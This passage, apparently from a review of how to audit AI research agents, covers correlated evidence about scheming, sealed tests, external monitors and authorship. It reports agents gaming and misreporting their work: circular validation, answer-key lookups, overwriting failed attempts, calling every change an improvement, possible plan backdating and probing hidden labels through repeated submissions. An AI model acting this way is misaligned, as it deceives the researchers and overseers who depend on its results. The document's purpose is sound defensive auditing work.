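Human researchers also overclaim, share assumptions and write papers to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and say that assessments will contain undetected errors whoever produces them. Their argument is therefore a weak case for leaving the work to humans, unless agents are worse. It is a stronger case against treating a large number of agents' papers as a large amount of evidence, since a laboratory can produce a thousand papers far more easily with copies of one model than with a thousand people.

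Chen and colleagues accept that agents can be dangerous on tasks that people can't judge well, but reply that benchmarks chosen in advance can show whether a fix for sycophancy or prompt injection works. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

This works for the narrower question of whether a method lowers a model's deception score. That is close to a crisp task, and an agent can answer it without deciding what deception is. Whether the lower score makes the model safe to deploy is still a fuzzy question. In Chen and colleagues' study, the winning method for deception improved the benchmark scores much more than it improved the score in an independent audit.

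It is also unclear how much benchmarks reveal about the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores, outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Automating fixes for measurable failures could still free people to work on this problem, as long as nobody mistakes a long list of fixed failures for an assessment of the whole model.

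A laboratory might also reduce shared errors by using models from different developers. Suppose five of the ten papers depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being false. Each group then gives odds of 9.6 to 1 against scheming, and together they give about 93 to 1. The chance of scheming falls from 9% to 1% with the same number of papers.

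Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that models differ in how often they err, but that doesn't make their errors independent. Two models could still fail on the same hard questions, because they learned from much of the same text and use the same published methods. If both agents assume in their studies that the model under test can't recognise a test, using agents from different developers doesn't help.

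### Ways to combine evidence, and what blocks them

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to make agents do this work reliably. One is to train them on a related task that people can check. For example, an agent that will have to design honesty tests could practise by predicting the results of existing ones, because each prediction has a clear right answer. The hope is that the agent learns what drives a model's behaviour.

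The agent learns to predict the existing tests, including their faults. Researchers lack the skill to recognise a good new test, so they cannot find out whether the agent also designs good ones. Completed research projects can partly address this problem. If a project finished after the model's training data ends, researchers can give the agent the project's early records and compare its conclusions with the project's eventual findings. But no finished project has established whether a superhuman model was scheming.

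Another approach, scalable oversight, helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge as a whole. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue for opposite answers, and the judge only has to decide the step that the outcome depends on. Other methods split a large question into smaller ones and use those answers to answer the large one.

Some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a different model. Combining the answers is even harder. Debate suits a chain of deductions, where one false step refutes the conclusion. In the example of the ten papers, every paper is correct, so a debater that attacked them one at a time would lose. It could win by attacking the claim that the papers are independent, but only if it noticed their shared assumption and could convince the judge that the assumption mattered.

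A Bayesian belief network makes such dependencies explicit. It is a diagram in which each point represents a claim and each arrow shows that one claim affects the probability of another. For the ten papers, arrows would run from the shared assumption to each of the ten results, and the calculation would automatically give 10 to 1. Researchers have proposed using these networks in safety cases.

However, a network contains only the dependencies its authors thought of, and someone has to supply the probabilities. The result is very sensitive to them. With a 30% chance that the assumption is false, the odds drop to about 3 to 1, while a 1% chance gives 100 to 1. Large networks also need many probabilities. A claim that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs 1,024 unless the network's authors simplify the relationship.

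Bowkis and colleagues' most unusual suggestion is "compactification", in which an agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate a better replacement. People could then examine those few studies closely.

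Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence does less damage when there are fewer studies. With three papers, the mistake turns 7.5 to 1 into 27 to 1, while with ten, it turns 10 to 1 into 59,049 to 1. But a replacement scores well if it faithfully reproduces the original conclusions, whether or not they are true. A perfect replacement for the ten papers would keep their shared assumption, and reviewers would still have to notice it. Simply asking an agent to pick the most important papers has a similar weakness, because people would have to trust its choice.

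Better procedures for human reviewers could help with some of this. One example is the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. The method can reduce random disagreement, but experts who share a false assumption may become more confident in it.

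They also propose experiments to measure the problem. Researchers could ask agents to forecast sets of related events and check whether the agents account for the connections. An agent that gives each of ten linked events a 90% chance may be right about each probability and still badly misjudge the chance that all ten will fail to happen. Researchers could compare the forecasts with what happens, but each set of events provides only one outcome, so testing forecasts of rare joint failures would take a great many sets.

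## Checking agents' claims from outside the run

No method of combining studies works well if the individual studies are wrong, and agents often submit results that they judged unreliable in their own reviews. An outside check is one that the agent under review can't skip or edit. A self-review doesn't qualify because the agent writes it, and a test script doesn't qualify if it is in a folder where the agent can change files.

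Even simple records, such as times, are more reliable when someone other than the agent running the experiment keeps them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five studies that an agent carried out alone, each with a deadline. In three of them, after its session was compacted, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. Fujimura could correct the times because a separate agent kept its own log.

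Outside checks differ in what they establish. These are examples from the honesty experiment:

| Check | Fault it could find | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The number matches the file | The report gives a gain of 6 points, but the results file gives 3 | The script counted failed requests as zeros |
| The code matches the method | The script counted failed requests as zeros | The gain came from lucky seeds |
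| The result survives a rerun | The gain disappears with new seeds | The questions don't measure honesty |
| The design supports the conclusion | A model that always answers "I don't know" would score 100% | An explanation that nobody has thought of |

The checks near the top are mostly mechanical, while those near the bottom need more judgment.

### Tracing numbers and reading code

To check a number, an auditor finds the file it came from and recomputes it. The ledger in the study of 936 agents linked about 2,050 numbers per study, which made such checks possible on a large scale. A program can follow every link, and a person can test a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen links are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are broken, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

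A ledger like this would have exposed the agent that halved an energy figure while writing its report, but not the agents that plotted rate-limit errors as a "collapse", because their numbers matched their files.

To check the code, an auditor starts from the headline number and works backwards through the script that computed it, looking at what went in and how the script scored it. This can be quick. Maier describes how the editor of the agents' journal, itself an agent, turned to reading code when the referees ran out of API credit. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious fault in each of three waiting submissions:

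- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Three out of three is a striking result, but the sample is tiny, and nobody tested how often the editor would have objected to sound code. The larger audits support the same conclusion. The judge built by Fei and colleagues, which could open the files, caught more of the failures that experts had marked than a model that read only the transcript did. The failures it reported were also more likely to be ones the experts had marked (85.4%, compared with 70.2% for the transcript-only model). Luo and colleagues' auditor likewise did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

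### Rerunning the study

A rerun can mean three different things:

| Type of rerun | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Same code, same seeds | Numbers that the code didn't produce |
| Same code, new seeds | Results that depended on luck |
| New code, written from the paper's description | Bugs, and steps that the paper left out |

Fujimura's procedure mainly used the first type. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question about a social or environmental problem, ran the study on a laptop, and wrote a paper. It also had to supply a single command that regenerated all the reported numbers, tables and figures. A reviewer from another model family, Claude Opus 5.5, then worked on a copy of the draft and its records. It ran the command, checked that plans came before results, and looked for earlier research on the question. Each review took 20 to 73 minutes.

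The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four of them. Its main objections concerned interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. In another draft, the agent tested whether embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images) help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. Scrambled embeddings, which it had planned as a control, changed the result as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract.

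The agent then had two hours to respond. Of the reviewer's 40 findings, it adopted 29 fully and 11 partly, and the wetlands paper now says that the embeddings' contribution "was not established". By contrast, agents in the audit by Fei and colleagues usually left severe flaws uncorrected after reviewing their own work. This suggests that agents act on a review when it comes from outside and they have time set aside to revise. But the two cases involved different models and tasks, and nobody reviewed the final versions, so some of the repairs may not have worked.

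Fujimura also notes that the reviewer reran the agent's own code, which would reproduce any bug in it. The study had no comparison condition without a reviewer, and no human has yet evaluated the papers.

Reruns are harder when an experiment takes days on expensive hardware. An auditor can rerun just part of it, as long as the agent doesn't know in advance which part. If an agent had invented one of the six scores in the honesty experiment, repeating one randomly chosen training job would have a one-in-six chance of exposing it. Re-marking only the saved answers would take much less computing and would test all six scores, but not the training. Outsiders need the records for either check, and Ding and colleagues found that most systems don't release the seeds or execution traces.

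### Turning criticisms into scripts

An auditor can often test a referee's claim that a flaw explains a result. Suppose a referee of the honesty experiment suspects that the gain comes from a few questions with near copies in the training data. A script can remove those questions and recompute the scores from the saved answers. If the gain disappears, the referee was right and the paper needs a new conclusion. Otherwise, the authors can just report the test.

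The guest editor of the agents' journal tested 276 criticisms, and about half of the major ones and a fifth of the minor ones overturned a headline conclusion. The other 175 didn't overturn anything, so testing criticisms can also keep authors from abandoning sound results.

The 101 successful criticisms may represent fewer than 101 failed papers, because several may have concerned the same paper. The scripts can also contain mistakes. The editor ran them on data that the authors had already deposited, so the scripts couldn't test objections that require new data, such as the objection that a method might fail on a larger model.

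Some faulty designs can't produce an unfavourable result. Fei and colleagues' judge flagged circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69.0% of runs, such as testing a method on data that could only confirm it. In 44.6%, the agent's conditions for disproving its hypothesis could not be met. These rates may be too high, since the judge had to find a minimum number of issues. Rerunning such an experiment would only reproduce its result without exposing the flaw, so an auditor should also ask what result would have counted against the claim.

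### Registering the plan

That question is easier to answer if the agent has to register a plan before it sees any results. For the honesty experiment, the plan would specify the two sets of dialogues, the 500 questions, the three seeds per condition, how to treat failed requests, and how large a gain would count as success. An outside server would store the plan with the date and a checksum, so the agent couldn't change it without being noticed.

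Registering a plan doesn't make an agent follow it, as the wetlands paper showed, but it lets a reviewer see when the agent departs from it. The plan's date also has to come from outside the run. Fujimura's agent kept its plans in its own Git repository, and Git lets a user choose the date on a commit. An agent could run an experiment, write a plan that fits the result, and backdate it.

Fujimura also registered the evaluation itself, including the models, the settings, a checksum for every system file, and a rule that every run counted once it had started. That rule prevents the selective reporting that makes a single conference acceptance hard to interpret. But after seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura changed the plan to count an earlier pilot and skip the last planned run, which the paper reports as a deviation. The change could have favoured the system, because Fujimura already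 knew the pilot's result. Readers can take that into account only because the original plan exists.

### Sealed tests and limits on submissions

A sealed test is a held-out set that the agent never sees. An outside program runs it only after the agent has submitted its final version. In the honesty experiment, another person could write 500 new questions, half about imaginary books and half about well-known real ones. A model that always said it didn't know would do badly on the questions about real books. The agent could still tune its method to its own questions, but that wouldn't improve its score on the sealed test.

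Within each run, *VeriEvolve* (2026), a system for developing AI agents that use tools, calls an external verifier only after the output is final, and the verdict never affects how the run ranks, repairs or stops its work. The paper discloses, however, that the developers use the verdicts between runs for three decisions, including which cases to refine next. Some information from the test therefore reaches later stages, and a laboratory that reuses a sealed set across many projects has the same problem.

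A laboratory that wants agents to get feedback during a run can limit the number of submissions instead. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no labels, and an agent changes one answer at a time to see whether its score rises or falls. With ten submissions, it can learn nine labels, which can raise its score by at most 1.8 percentage points. With 501, it can learn every label. Rounding the score to the nearest whole point only slows this down, because the agent can change answers until the rounded score moves and then test labels one at a time at that threshold.

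Wen and colleagues likewise found that no practical limit stopped such tricks. It is better to give agents plenty of feedback on one dataset and compute the final score on another that they can't see.

### Taking the acceptance decision away from the agent

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compares loops that decide whether to keep a change based on the agent's own report, another model's judgment, or a measured outcome. The agent called its change an improvement in every cycle, so a loop that relied on its report kept every change.

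Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, moved the decision into a separate monitor program. The monitor starts the agent, waits until an evaluation has finished and the result files have stopped changing, and then sends a summary of the evidence to another language model that acts as a judge. Depending on the judge's answer, the monitor can do nothing, send a correction, or restart an agent that has declared its work finished.

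They tested it on a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world. The agent produced two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in score for boreal forests | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The aggressive version's overall score was higher by only 0.0007, which is within the noise. It lowered predicted burning almost everywhere, which improved predictions in regions with few fires but made them much worse for boreal forests. This regional difference wasn't visible in the overall average.

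The monitor also stopped agents from finishing too early. In one run, it made the agent try combinations of changes that the agent had skipped, though the agent still kept the original model. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that encouraged the agent to borrow ideas from other fields didn't keep it from stopping after one shallow pass.

The main evidence comes from a single run, as Srinivasan and Paragiri acknowledge. The judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so a difference between models can't explain the better decision. The regional scores may explain it, since a fixed rule against any regional drop of more than 0.05 would have led to the same choice. But the agent's standard prompt already required regional checks, and an agent given only that prompt still made the boreal predictions worse. A required check seems to work better when something outside the agent applies it.

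An agent can also pass by making the question easier, unless changing the question requires an outside decision. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), about algorithms for chip design, describes a rule against narrowing the problem or substituting another measure without an explicit decision to change the question. Under such a rule, the agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't have answered criticism just by claiming less. In the chip-design work, separately prepared tests that the agent couldn't rewrite also checked the working program rather than the agent's description of it.

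External validation of agents' claims is still rare. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that run the whole research loop without human intervention. Only one had external validation inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### How much can people check?

Many of these checks still end with human review, and agents can produce results much faster than people can review them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, two researchers gave coding agents topics in optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed laboratory programmes, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53. The three-day figure is an assumption, which the researchers think is more likely too low than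 too high.

Many scientists in other fields also spend a good part of the time AI saves them on checking its work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Of those who saved time, 46% said they spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics. On average, the academics followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers without sending another message.

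The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about what they would need in order to trust agents. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, as well as checking an agent's answer, scientists may need to know which sources it left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. Ai2 suggests tests for these things, such as whether a coding agent reads files it has no permission to use, but hasn't yet tried them.

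Programs can do some of the checking, but somebody has to check the programs too. In the swarm experiment, agents reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the certificate checker had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 results remained, though a new attempt with the repaired checker reached 203. A checker can also work correctly but verify the wrong statement. Torres notes that a theorem in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication differed from the version that a computer had checked.

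Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. Models from different developers may make less similar errors. MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that Torres describes, therefore draws its reviewers from different model families where possible.

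People can also check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends. If experts found no errors in 60 claims, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 5%. At three days per claim, though, checking 60 claims would take 180 days, longer than reviewing all 53 items in the swarm experiment. Sampling saves time only when there are far more claims than in that experiment, or when each one is quick to check.

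### Who answers for the paper?

Journals rely on authors to check their own work and to answer questions about it later. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues that an agent can't be an author because it can't take moral responsibility. The people who use it must oversee its work, disclose what it did, and answer for the results. If a result can't be reproduced, somebody has to explain why, and bad data can do harm, for example by leading regulators to approve an unsafe medical product.

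One objection is that a paper would then have no eligible author if an agent did nearly everything and a person only suggested minor edits. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should be more involved from the start. Failing that, a person could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, all of which would also help find errors.

*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) accepts that an AI can't answer for a paper but denies that scientific authors must be able to. Levy offers, as one option, making authors responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* points out that large collaborations already make it unrealistic for every author to answer for everything, but adds that at least some authors must make sure someone investigates any question about the paper's accuracy.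 An agent whose session has ended can't do that, so a paper by agents needs at least one person who can, whether or not journals call that person an author.

The norms in *AI and authorship* require human authors to verify all the data, code, statistics and conclusions that AI helped to produce, but making authors responsible doesn't give them more time to check. An author with 45 papers from a few weeks of agents' work could sign them all without reading them, and readers couldn't tell. It would be more useful if authors listed which checks they had done themselves, which they had left to programs or other agents, and which nobody had done.

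### An audit order for one hour

A reviewer who has one hour and access to the run's files can't verify everything, but can look first for the faults most likely to overturn the main claim:

| Minutes | Step | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Write down the main claim and a result that would refute it, then start a rerun in the background | An AI reviewer reproduced the numbers in five drafts, taking 20–73 minutes for each full review |
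| 5–10 | Compare the paper with the registered plan and the list of all runs | This exposed the ignored rule in the wetlands paper |
| 10–15 | Trace the main numbers to their files | Agents recomputed headline findings this way and reproduced all they tested |
| 15–35 | Read the code that loads the data and computes the main score | An AI editor found faults in three of three submissions, and AI auditors did better with files in two larger tests |
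| 35–50 | Turn the most serious criticism into a script and run it on the saved outputs | 49% of major criticisms overturned a headline conclusion |
| 50–60 | Read the rerun's output, then accept, narrow or reject the claim and record why | Nobody has tested this step |

The reviewer starts the rerun early because it can continue while they read. If the rerun would take too long, they can recompute the scores from saved outputs instead. The reviewer spends the most time reading code because a fault there can make every later number meaningless.

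The reviewer should stop as soon as a necessary check fails. Similarly, in *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work for clients, high scores elsewhere can't make up for such a failure. The framework also requires a check that the evidence belongs to the version submitted, which matters here because an agent may have changed its code after producing the results.

AI reviewers did nearly all the tests in the table, and a person may take much longer to read the same code. A human reviewer could first ask a model from a different developer to read the code, and then personally check each fault the model reports. Nobody has tested the complete order with human reviewers. A fair test would give them a mix of sound papers and papers with planted faults, have half the reviewers use the order, and compare how many faults each group found and how many sound papers each wrongly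 rejected.

Checking each of the 53 items from the swarm experiment for an hour would take about seven working days instead of 160. That would be enough to find some of the weakest claims, but not to show that the others are correct or new.
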